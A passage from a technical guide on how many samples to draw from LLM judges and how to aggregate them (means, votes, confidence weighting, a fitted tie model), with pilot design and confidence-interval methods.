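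The classical version of the formula assumes that all measurements are equally good and have the same true value. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) calls this assumption usually unrealistic for test items. Repeated scores from one judge fit it much better, because they come from the same model, prompt and settings. Scores from different judges fit it less well, and *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) treated its result as an upper bound when it applied the formula to a panel of five models.

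Reliability also depends on how much the answers differ. In Yagubyan's data, the within-question variance of 0.359 was 44.7% of the total, so the standard deviation between answers was about 0.67 points. If that standard deviation had been 2 points, with the same judges and the same noise, a single score would have had a reliability of 0.92. Reliability measured on easily separated answers is therefore a poor guide to how many samples a close comparison needs.

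### Recommendations from five runs to fifty

Other researchers have settled on different numbers. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, chose ten runs for scoring the safety of language models. Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026), in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, chose 50 for scoring photographs of lecture boards. The numbers differ largely because each had to meet a different standard:

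| Study | Runs | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | At least 5 | Enough repeats to publish a flip rate with a confidence interval |
| Gautam and colleagues | 10 | A safety score stable to about 1 point in 100 |
| Yagubyan | 11 | A 95% match with the 50-vote verdict, averaged over questions |
| Hirschenberger and colleagues | 50 | An average score that further runs barely change |

Ayyagari's five runs measure instability but would not always remove it. The study's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an overall flip rate of 4.9% on one benchmark, but about 40% on the items where it ever changed its verdict. Most items therefore need fewer than five votes, but those with changing verdicts need more.

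In the safety study, one model questions another in eight scenarios and a judge grades each conversation. Each run repeats both the conversations and the grading, so the judge is not the only source of variation. For models with their normal safety training, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, while the average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9.

The second figure makes ten runs look more precise than they are, because the nine runs are part of the ten. If the noise is independent, that overlap alone would shrink the gap from 8.3 to 0.9. With the same noise, a ten-run average would typically lie about 2.8 points from the average of unlimited runs. That may still be good enough for Gautam and colleagues, who wanted to detect differences of 5 to 20 points between models, but it does not meet a one-point standard.

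Hirschenberger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score one photograph 5,000 times and measured how much the averages of smaller sets varied. The standard deviation of these averages fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of scores in a set. They chose sets of 50 because the curve looked nearly flat from there, but a curve of this shape never fully levels off, so the choice depends on how much precision the user wants. The photograph's readability score was 9 in 86% of runs and 8 in the rest. With that much variation, the average of ten scores has a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 points, and the average of 50 has one of about 0.1.

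For an average score, a user can choose the margin first and calculate the number of runs from it. If *d* is the largest acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence,

$$k \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

Yagubyan's scores have a standard deviation of 0.60. With that spread, a margin of half a point takes six runs, a quarter of a point takes about 22, and a tenth of a point takes about 140. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs.

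The number of repeats needed can depend as much on the judge and the task as on the standard. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three newer judges scored 15 law-exam essays three times each at temperature zero. Their agreement with themselves, where 1 is perfect, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. If we treat those figures as single-score reliabilities, averaging two scores would raise even the lowest to 0.93. Fifteen essays are a small basis for a general rule, but users of these judges have little reason to start with ten runs.

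Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, found even less variation in yes-or-no checks of AI-written performance reviews and career statements. Judges repeated each check 5 to 30 times and gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time. Their explanations varied much more. On some checks that involved counting words, only about 19% of the explanations agreed on the most common count. More votes would hardly have changed those verdicts, but a user relying on the explanation would have seen a different one on most runs.

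### Verdicts that are stable and wrong

Repeated votes settle on a wrong verdict as readily as on a right one, so a low flip rate does not show that a judge is right. Yagubyan describes votes that depart from the majority as "incorrect", but the study had no human labels, so its curve shows only how quickly the judges' verdicts settle.

The largest study of this problem, Ding's analysis discussed earlier, tested question answering rather than judging. It covered 265,000 responses from runs by 53 students. The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the models. On GPQA Diamond, its majority answer was right 48% of the time overall and only 52% of the time when at least 80% of its responses agreed.

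The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers to the same questions, but its majority answer was right slightly more often, 52% of the time. Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test of three Claude models, where the most consistent model was less accurate than the middle one.

The students wrote their own prompts, which makes it harder to tell how much of the agreement came from the model. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed the data and ran a more controlled experiment on five open models, using the same procedure throughout. For each question, they used some runs to estimate which wrong answers the model tended to give, then simulated independent responses with the same tendencies. The simulation reproduced almost all of the agreement on wrong answers in the other runs. A model's samples can therefore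 agree strongly on a mistake even when they are independent, because the model tends to give the same wrong answer each time.

Direct evidence from judges supports this. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, like Qwen 3 8B described earlier, was highly repeatable but biased. It had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 but chose the answer in one position about 62% of the time.

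The lecture-board study lets us compare qualities scored by the same judge. To measure the judge's consistency, Hirschenberger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each of 32 photographs 150 times. Separately, four people rated 100 photographs, and the researchers compared their average ratings with the judge's averages over 50 runs. The last column shows how well each person's ratings matched the average of the other three.

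| Quality | Spread between runs, as a share of the mean | Judge's correlation with people | People's correlation with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 4.9% | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Organization | 5.3% | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Visual elements | 8.6% | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The judge's scores varied most from run to run on visual elements, the quality on which it agreed best with people. Its organization scores varied less but had almost no relation to the human ratings. Averaging 50 runs had already removed nearly all the sampling noise, so more runs could not have brought the organization scores into line with the human ratings.

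## Choosing how to combine the samples

Once a judge has written several evidence chains for an item, an aggregation rule turns them into one result. The choice of rule costs little compared with the samples, but it affects how accurate the result is and can decide whether extra samples help or do harm. Six kinds of rule are in use, and each throws away something different:

| Rule | Result | What it discards |
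|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common verdict or score | The size of the majority, the distance between scores, the explanations |
| Median | The middle score | How far the other scores lie from the middle, the explanations |
| Mean | The average score | How much the scores disagree, the explanations |
| Confidence-weighted vote | The verdict with the most total confidence | The size of the majority, the explanations |
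| A model that reads all the samples | A new verdict | Nothing at the start, but the model may ignore the vote count |
| A rule fitted to labelled examples | The verdict that best fits the pattern of votes | The explanations |

### Means, medians and votes

Suppose a judge scores one answer 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and another 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The majority vote and the median are 4 for both answers, while the means are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) similarly argues that taking the most likely score from a judge's probabilities can give two different distributions the same number, while the expected score can distinguish them. The mean can also hide differences, since five 3s and the scores 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 both average 3.

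Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the three rules on the same samples. Two judges scored answers from BIGGEN-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, five times each on a scale from 1 to 5. The figures are correlations with human scores:

| Rule | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One run, most probable tokens | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| Majority of five | 0.647 | 0.625 |
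| Median of five | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Mean of five | 0.666 | 0.641 |

For GPT-4o, replacing the majority with the mean raised the correlation with human scores more (0.019) than going from one run to a majority of five (0.012), without requiring more samples. The researchers also tested prompts without the scoring criteria or the reference answer and, for GPT-4o, without the written reasoning. The mean correlated best with human scores in all 12 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to cases where the judge's score varies between two values, because a mean can fall between them, for example at 4.5.

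*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a larger gap between the mean and the majority vote when the scores came from reworded versions of one prompt. Across three datasets, the mean had correlations of 0.54 to 0.55 with human scores, and the majority vote had correlations of 0.44 to 0.47. A rule that required more than half of the scores to agree did better, at 0.55 to 0.63, but the paper suggests discarding the items without such agreement, which are probably harder. When the researchers used the mean for those items instead, the correlation on two of the three datasets was lower than when they used the mean for every item.

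The median is useful when an occasional score is badly wrong. If four samples give an answer 9 and a fifth misreads the scale and gives it 1, the mean is 7.4 and the median is 9. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, takes the median of its three judges' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't move the result. Those judges decide whether specific facts and actions appear, so an average of 0.67 would not match any judge's decision. Fractional averages are not a problem when the judges score overall quality.

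### Using the judge's whole score distribution

An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible score can calculate the mean without sampling scores, by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared this mean with the most likely score, which is what a judge returns at temperature zero. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models on 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. The judges scored answers one at a time, scored two together, or named the better of two, with and without a written explanation. A judge received half a point for a tie.

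The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the RewardBench results for judges that scored one answer at a time, from 1 to 9:

| Judge | Explanation first | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Nearly all of the gain from using the mean comes from ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right answer on 72% of those. Since a tie already counted as half a correct answer, this adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. The same calculation gives 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points. Medians tied about as often as GPT-4o's most likely scores and were only slightly more accurate, at 84.6% for GPT-4o and 73.6% for Llama.

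The table also shows that using the mean helped less after the judge wrote an explanation. Writing one narrowed GPT-4o's distribution of scores. When GPT-4o chose the better of two answers, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

What this implies for extra samples depends on where the variation in a score comes from. If *S* is the score and *c* the explanation before it, the variance of a single sample has two parts:

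$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid c)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[S \mid c]\right)$$

A judge's score can vary after a given explanation, and it can also vary between explanations. If the distribution of scores after one explanation is narrow, drawing a second score from it is nearly useless, but a second explanation may still lead to a different score. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured only the variation after a given explanation, because their judges wrote one explanation per prompt. If the variation between explanations is also small, as it seems to be for judges whose votes hardly ever differ, extra samples can remove little noise.

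When a judge writes only a score, the average that unlimited samples would approach can be calculated from one request that returns the probability of each score. Repeated sampling can therefore be unnecessary if the provider reveals those probabilities and the judge does not need to reason. Yamauchi and colleagues found that GPT-4o did not need to reason on their task. When the prompt included full criteria and a reference answer, the mean of five scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.664 without reasoning and 0.666 with it.

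Probabilities are also useful when a judge compares two answers in both orders. Suppose it prefers Answer 1 with 90% probability in one order and Answer 2 with 60% probability in the other. Turning each result into a verdict produces a tie, while averaging the probabilities favours Answer 1 by 65% to 35%. When Llama-3.1-8B compared RewardBench answers and could declare a tie, averaging the probabilities before taking the most likely verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

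### Weighting votes by confidence

A confidence-weighted vote adds up the judge's confidence in each answer across samples. That confidence can be either the judge's own stated estimate or the probability of the text it wrote. Two samples at 90% for Answer 1 would outweigh three at 50% for Answer 2.

Weighting votes by confidence helps only if correct samples tend to have higher confidence than incorrect ones on the same item. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), replacing a majority vote with a confidence-weighted one changed average accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 or −0.8 points, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. The loss came with a model that stated only a few different confidence values, so the weights were nearly uninformative. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), weighted votes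 over 16 samples beat majority votes on eight classification tasks, and numerical confidence worked better than labels such as "very confident". The researchers advise testing the method on the intended task before using it.

There is some reason to doubt that weighting votes by confidence works for judges. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench and found that most overstated their confidence. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of pairs, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 39 points on average. Overconfidence alone would not spoil a weighted vote, because a judge that overstates every probability by the same amount still ranks its samples correctly. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found a more serious problem, which is that judges comparing two passages for relevance to a search query had almost the same average confidence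 in correct and incorrect verdicts.

Weighting samples by how much they agree may work better than weighting them by the model's confidence in its answers. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 responses from a small Qwen model for each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and split them into 16 groups of eight. Their method gave each group a vote for its most common answer, then transferred part of that vote to groups with similar reasoning. The more the responses in a group disagreed, the larger the part transferred. Accuracy rose from 40.7% with a majority vote to 42.2%, and the whole gain came from the measure of agreement. The model's own estimate of whether an answer was true was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because the 1.5-point gain came from 128 responses per question, it is little help in deciding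 between three samples and ten.

### Letting a model read the samples

Voting does not use the evidence in the explanations. If one sample in five points out a factual error that the other four miss, a majority vote overrules it, but a model that reads all five could check the claim and choose the minority verdict. This requires one more request with a long prompt, and the verdict again depends on a single model output. Tian and colleagues use a model in this way to combine critiques from different models.

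Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (ICML 2026), using repeated samples from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge compared pairs of answers or translations on eight tasks and could declare a tie. With 12 samples per pair, a vote weighted by the probability of the generated text beat a plain majority vote on one of the eight tasks. They also had the model read its own samples and either select the most consistent response or write a new one. Both methods beat the majority vote on the same two tasks.

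Selecting the most consistent response raised accuracy from 53.9% to 59.0% on Chinese-to-English translation and from 42.4% to 47.5% on Factuality. On the other six tasks, this extra request made the result slightly or clearly worse. The rule that did best on all eight uses only the vote counts and a small set of labelled examples.

### What a tie means

A tie can be the correct verdict, a sign that the judge can't tell two answers apart, or a habit that the prompt encourages. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) interprets ties according to the pair. If two answers differ only in presentation, a tie shows that the judge has ignored the presentation. If one answer is moderately better, a tie means that the judge has lost the ability to see the difference.

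Allowing ties can reduce a judge's position preference. Dadkhahi and colleagues took 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equal and had judges compare each pair in both orders. When ties were not allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With ties allowed, it picked the first 220 times and the second 199 times, and declared 253 ties.

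How often a judge declares a tie depends heavily on the prompt and the model. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared ties in 12.4% to 37.6% of comparisons under three differently worded prompts for the same judgment, while Qwen3-Next-80B declared ties in about 5% under one of those prompts. The relevance judges in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* declared ties on roughly 24% to 45% of pairs in which one passage was better, though they rarely chose the worse passage. Taking more samples from the same judge with the same prompt more exactly reproduces its tendency to declare many or few ties.

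### A rule fitted to labelled examples

Dadkhahi and colleagues use labelled examples to fit a rule for interpreting a judge's votes. They sample the judge *n* times on each pair of answers, with half the samples in each order, so their *n* = 12 means six samples per order. Each vote is for Answer 1, Answer 2 or a tie, and $c_+$, $c_-$ and $c_0$ denote the respective counts.

The rule reduces the counts to two numbers. One measures how far Answer 1 leads among the votes that chose a winner, and the other how common ties are:

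$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{c_+ + 1}{c_- + 1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c_0 + 1}{n + 1}$$

The added ones prevent division by zero or taking the logarithm of zero when a count is zero. A positive *s* favours Answer 1, a negative *s* favours Answer 2, and *t* rises towards zero as ties become more common.

Three fitted parameters then turn these numbers into a strength of preference, *u*, and a tendency to tie, *η*:

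$$u = \beta s, \qquad \eta = \eta_0 + \gamma t$$

Here *β* controls how much a lead counts, $\eta_0$ sets the general level of ties in the labels, and *γ* controls how much the judge's own tie votes count. The probabilities of the three possible labels follow from a model that Roger Davidson published in 1970 for comparisons with ties:

$$p_+ = \frac{e^{u}}{Z}, \qquad p_- = \frac{e^{-u}}{Z}, \qquad p_0 = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{u} + e^{-u} + e^{\eta}$$

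The last step picks the verdict with the smallest expected error. Dadkhahi and colleagues count an error of 1 when only one of the verdict and the label is a tie, and an error of 2 when the verdict names the wrong winner. The expected error is therefore $2p_- + p_0$ for choosing Answer 1, $p_+ + p_-$ for a tie and $2p_+ + p_0$ for choosing Answer 2.

Choosing Answer 1 beats declaring a tie when $2p_- + p_0 < p_+ + p_-$, which simplifies to $p_+ > p_- + p_0$. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, an answer wins only if its probability exceeds one half. An evaluator who cares only about accuracy should return the most probable label. With probabilities of 40% for Answer 1, 35% for a tie and 25% for Answer 2, the published rule returns a tie, even though Answer 1 is the most probable label.

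Consider two pairs with 12 votes each. On one, the votes split 5 to 4 with 3 ties, and on the other 9 to 0 with 3 ties. With the illustrative parameters *β* = 1, $\eta_0$ = 1 and *γ* = 0.5, the calculation runs as follows:

| | 5 to 4, 3 ties | 9 to 0, 3 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, *s* | 0.09 | 1.15 |
| Tie evidence, *t* | −1.18 | −1.18 |
| Probability that Answer 1 is better | 31% | 63% |
| Probability of a tie | 43% | 30% |
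| Probability that Answer 2 is better | 26% | 6% |
| Expected error if the verdict is Answer 1 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Expected error if the verdict is a tie | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Expected error if the verdict is Answer 2 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| Fitted rule returns | Tie | Answer 1 |
| Majority vote returns | Answer 1 | Answer 1 |

To fit the parameters, the evaluator needs pairs with both judge votes and reference labels. Searching directly for the parameters with the lowest error is awkward, because a small change in a parameter usually changes no verdict at all. Dadkhahi and colleagues instead minimise a score that varies smoothly:

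$$\left(p_- - H_-\right)^2 + \left(p_- + p_0 - H_0\right)^2$$

$H_-$ is 1 if the label is Answer 2 and 0 otherwise, and $H_0$ is 1 if the label is Answer 2 or a tie and 0 otherwise. For the 5-to-4 pair, the penalty is 0.16 if the label is a tie, 0.54 if it is Answer 1 and 0.65 if it is Answer 2. A standard optimisation program finds the parameters with the lowest average penalty in one offline run. Applying them to a new pair takes no further requests to the judge.

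The same votes can lead to different verdicts on different tasks. With the average parameters fitted for Chinese-to-English translation, a 6-to-3 split with 3 ties is enough for a win. With those fitted for mathematics, even 9 to 0 with 3 ties comes out as a tie, and only a unanimous vote of 12 produces a winner. (The fits varied between random subsets of the labels, so these thresholds are approximate.)

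### How the fitted rule compared with majority voting

The tests used two translation tasks, with labels from a majority of six human ratings, and six tasks built from RewardBench 2. For each task, the researchers fitted the rule to a random 5% of the pairs, tested it on the rest and averaged over 100 such splits. Accuracy with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge was:

| Task | Pairs labelled a tie | Majority, 4 samples | Majority, 12 | Fitted, 4 | Fitted, 12 |
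|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 23.7% | 44.2% | 46.7% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Chinese to English | 18.3% | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |
| Factuality | 53.3% | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Focus | 49.5% | 62.9% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 49.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Precise instructions | 50.0% | 55.6% | 53.0% | 57.2% | 60.5% |
| Safety | 49.8% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
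| Ties | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.2% | 90.5% | 91.8% |

Extra samples raised the fitted rule's accuracy on every task but lowered the majority vote's accuracy on all six RewardBench tasks. The majority vote also lost accuracy on all six with two other judges, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B. Most of the fitted rule's gains levelled off near 12 samples. On Factuality, the rule's average error fell from 0.487 with four samples to 0.451 with 12 and 0.448 with 20.

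On Factuality, the fitted rule was only slightly more accurate than ignoring the judge and always answering "tie". Since 53.3% of the pairs were labelled ties, always answering "tie" would be right 53.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.467. With four samples, the fitted rule was barely more accurate than that and had a larger average error. With 12 samples, it was about three points more accurate. The judge's votes helped much more on mathematics, where always answering "tie" would be right 49.8% of the time and the fitted rule was right 72.3% of the time.

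The fitted rule also made different kinds of error from the majority vote. On Factuality, it recognised 75% of the ties, compared with 8% for the majority vote. When a pair had a real winner, the fitted rule named it only 34% of the time, compared with 81%. It called most of the others ties and named the wrong answer on 3% of them, compared with 15% for the majority vote. The fitted rule is therefore preferable for avoiding false winners, but the majority vote is more useful for finding the better answer.

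### Why more votes made the majority worse

Dadkhahi and colleagues show that a majority vote tied on only about 6% of Factuality pairs, but they do not test why its accuracy fell between 4 and 12 samples. The following explanation is an inference from how votes settle.

Suppose two answers are labelled a tie, and each sample votes for Answer 1 with probability 40%, for Answer 2 with probability 30% and for a tie with probability 30%. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples almost always wrongly picks Answer 1. If many Factuality pairs are like this, extra votes remove correct ties that a small sample would have returned by luck. Extra votes also improve verdicts on pairs with a real winner, but fewer than half of the pairs have one.

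Even splits may have added to the effect. If a judge never votes for a tie and is equally likely to favour either answer, four votes split 2 to 2 in 37.5% of cases, while 12 votes split 6 to 6 in 22.6%. A vote that treats an even split as a tie would therefore return more ties with four samples than with 12, which would help the accuracy of the four-sample vote where half of the labels are ties.

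The results on the other tasks fit both explanations. Majority accuracy fell on the six tasks where ties made up about half or more of the labels, and rose on the two translation tasks, where ties made up less than a quarter. A direct test would compare the share of ties returned at each number of samples.

Some of the apparent error may also come from the labels. RewardBench 2 sorts answers into accepted and rejected, and the researchers labelled a pair a tie if both answers came from the same group. Two false answers therefore count as equal even if one is nearly right. A judge that consistently prefers the nearly right one is following its instructions, but taking more votes makes its verdict disagree with the label more often. The fitted rule can learn this labelling convention, so part of its advantage may come from matching the labels rather than from judging the answers better.

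### Comparison with eight human raters

Dadkhahi and colleagues compared the judge with eight human raters on Chinese-to-English translation. They left out one rater at a time, took the majority opinion of the other seven as the label, and measured how often the left-out rater and the judge matched it. Using the fitted rule, the judge matched the label more often than four of the raters with two samples, five raters with four samples, six with eight samples and seven with 12.

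Two of those seven wins were narrow, at 57.3% against 56.7% and 60.9% against 60.6%. With about 1,800 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of more than two points, so it is safer to count at least five wins and two results that were roughly level. The rule had also learned from labelled pairs how often the group called ties, and the human raters' votes were not adjusted in this way. The result supports using this judge in place of one typical rater on this task, but its verdicts from 12 samples still matched the group's opinion only 51% to 62% of the time.

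### How many labels the rule needs

Increasing the labelled pairs from 20 to between 60 and 80 reduced the error sharply, but adding more beyond about 100 changed it by less than 0.002. Even 20 labelled pairs were enough to beat majority voting on the two tasks the researchers highlight, English-to-German translation and mathematics.

The labels should come from the task the judge will perform. Parameters fitted to one RewardBench task usually worked on the others, with Factuality as an exception, but parameters rarely transferred well between translation and RewardBench. The parameters probably need to be refitted for a new prompt too. For Chinese-to-English translation, the researchers tried one prompt that led the judge to declare too many ties and another that led to too few. When they fitted the parameters separately for each prompt, the rule's average error was about 0.04 lower than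 the majority vote's in both cases. They did not test parameters fitted under one prompt on votes from the other.

### When a mean or a vote is enough

If the judge has to choose between two answers and there are no ties, this fitted rule gives the same verdict as the majority vote on every pair for any positive *β*. This is because $p_+$ exceeds one half exactly when *u* is positive, which happens when Answer 1 has more votes. Labelled examples are therefore better used to check the judge's accuracy.

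Taking the mean score is enough when the judge gives scores and the aim is to rank answers. The mean needs no labels, and it did better than the median and the majority in Yamauchi and colleagues' comparisons. It also breaks most ties, as it did in Lail and Markham's tests. An evaluator who wants to allow ties can count two answers as equal when their means differ by less than a chosen amount.

A similar shortcut works for three-way votes. Each vote for Answer 1 counts as +1, each vote for Answer 2 as −1 and each tie as 0. Answer 1 wins if the average is above 0.5, Answer 2 wins if it is below −0.5, and anything else is a tie. The 5-to-4 pair averages 0.08, which is a tie, and the 9-to-0 pair averages 0.75, which is a win for Answer 1. When three of the 12 votes are ties, this rule gives the same verdict as the fitted rule with the illustrative parameters, however the other nine votes are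 divided. Dadkhahi and colleagues did not test a vote with an adjustable threshold, so their results don't show how much of the gain requires three parameters. An evaluator with a few dozen labels can try several thresholds first, then use the full rule only if it does better on labelled pairs kept out of the fitting.

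## Estimating the curve for a particular judge from a small pilot

Published curves come from other judges, prompts and items, and the gain from extra samples depends on all three. An evaluator can measure the curve for one particular judge with a pilot, which means running that judge several times on a small set of items that people have already labelled. The steps are:

1. Collect labelled items that resemble the judge's future work, and set some aside at random for the final report.
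2. Fix the model version, prompt, temperature, aggregation rule and treatment of ties.
3. Draw the samples in separate requests, and save every verdict or score as well as the combined result.
4. Calculate accuracy at each *k*.
5. Put an interval around the gain over one sample.
6. Choose *k*, then measure accuracy at that *k* on the items set aside.

A new pilot is needed if anything in step 2 changes. For example, Llama 3.1-8B gained 2.57 points from five votes at a temperature of 2.0, but the gain disappeared when Liu ran the same pairs of questions at 0.2.

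### Averaging over subsets of a pool

The direct way to carry out step 4 is to draw a pool of samples for each item, say nine, and reuse it for every smaller *k*. Accuracy at *k* = 3 is then the average over all the ways of picking three samples from the nine. For a majority vote between two verdicts, a formula replaces the picking. If *x* of an item's *n* samples are right, the share of subsets of size *k* with a correct majority is

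$$T_k = \sum_{j > k/2} \binom{x}{j}\binom{n-x}{k-j} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose six of an item's nine samples are correct. Of the 84 subsets of three, 20 contain three correct samples and 45 contain two, so the majority is correct in 65 subsets and $T_3$ is 65/84, or 77.4%. The average of $T_3$ over all items is the estimated accuracy with three votes.

Averaged scores have no such formula, but a program can average the scores in each subset and check which answer wins. If there are too many subsets, a random selection is enough. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) estimated voting accuracy on mathematics problems this way. When matching answers had to be regrouped within each subset, it used every subset if there were at most 65,536, and 16,384 of them if there were more. It broke ties at random, which avoids the zigzag between odd and even *k*.

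Liu proves that *n* samples per item determine the accuracy of a majority vote over *k* samples only up to *k* = *n*, however many items there are. At larger *k*, two test sets can differ in accuracy even if they produce the same counts of correct samples.

Estimates close to that limit are also less reliable than they look. Nine samples contain 84 subsets of three but only one of nine, and any two different subsets of eight share seven samples. Averaging over subsets that overlap this much removes little noise, so a bend at the end of a curve may be due to chance.

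Peng and colleagues ran judges nine times on a fifth of their benchmark and reported how balanced accuracy changed from one vote to three, five, seven and nine. For GPT-OSS-120B on coding sessions, the changes were +0.6, −0.1, −1.3 and −3.6 points. The largest drop came between seven and nine votes, and at nine, all the runs are combined into one verdict per item. The category shares imply that this part of the test had 169 checks, 18 of them about planning. The overall score averages four categories equally, so one planning check can move it by 1.4 points or more.

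They explain the decline by separating the checks that GPT-OSS-120B got right in most of its nine runs from those it got wrong in most. The second group made up 19.8% of the checks, and accuracy on it fell from 10.5% with one vote to 0% with nine. The explanation is sound in principle, but the zero follows from the grouping, because if the judge is right in at most four of nine runs, the majority vote of all nine must be wrong. To test the explanation, an evaluator would group the checks using some of the runs and take votes among the others.

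Some programs draw the *k* samples with replacement, so the same sample can appear twice in one vote. This treats the share of correct samples in the pool as the judge's true success rate, which biases the curve. For an item with a success rate of 0.6 and a pool of nine samples, a vote of three is correct 64.8% of the time, but drawing with replacement gives an average estimate of 63.3%. For a vote of nine, the true figure is 73.3% and the estimate averages 67.3%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), an early study of voting on mathematics, used this approximation on the condition that *k* be much smaller than the pool. Drawing without replacement avoids the bias and takes no extra computation.

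### Intervals that count items, not calls

A pilot with 200 items and nine samples each produces 1,800 verdicts, but it still covers only 200 items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against calculating a standard error from the pooled answers, because answers to the same question are not independent. The calculation should use one average per question.

The size of the mistake depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the correctness of two samples on the same item. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites the standard correction from survey research, which multiplies the variance by

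$$1 + \rho\,(n-1)$$

Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and *ρ* is 0.47. Treating the 1,800 verdicts as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 2.0 points. The correction multiplies the variance by 4.8, so the real margin is 4.4 points. The same problem arose with simulated survey respondents in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), where 500 respondents shared at most 120 distinct prompts. Resampling prompts instead of respondents made the median interval 2.27 times as wide.

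The relevant interval for choosing *k* is the one around the gain. Each item contributes the difference $T_k - T_1$, and the standard error of the average gain is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of items. Miller recommends such paired differences for comparing two models on the same questions, because the difficulty the models share cancels out.

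A confidence interval for kappa needs a bootstrap because kappa is not an average over items. A program draws as many items as the pilot contains, with replacement, keeps all the samples for each item, and recalculates kappa. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several items come from one source, such as ten checks on the same report, the program should draw whole reports instead of individual items.

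These methods are less reliable with small pilots. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested interval methods by simulation and warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software, evalstats, picks a method suited to the sample size and reports nothing below 15 items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the normal distribution with fewer than a few hundred items, which would include many pilots. An interval from 200 items is still a useful rough guide, but if its lower end is just above zero, it is weak evidence of a gain.

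### Why the best *k* looks better than it is

An evaluator who measures accuracy at several values of *k* and reports the highest result will overstate accuracy on average, because the highest result is partly due to luck. Suppose two values of *k* have the same true accuracy, and the standard error of their measured difference is 2 points. The higher measurement will be too high by 0.8 points on average, and this bias grows as more values of *k* are compared.

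Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured this effect on public model rankings in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top model's first score was off by an average of 2.4 points. The effect should be smaller when choosing *k*, because all the candidates share the same items and many of the same samples, so their errors tend to be correlated.

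This bias grows further if the evaluator also uses the pilot to choose the prompt, temperature or aggregation rule. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examined systems that repeatedly revise an instruction and keep the revisions that score well on a small set of items. The gains measured on that set were too high by 1.8 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the set's size. Scoring only the original and final instructions on items never used for selection removed the bias, and 64 such items were enough to be useful. Step 6 applies the same remedy to the choice of *k*.

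### What two calls per item can establish

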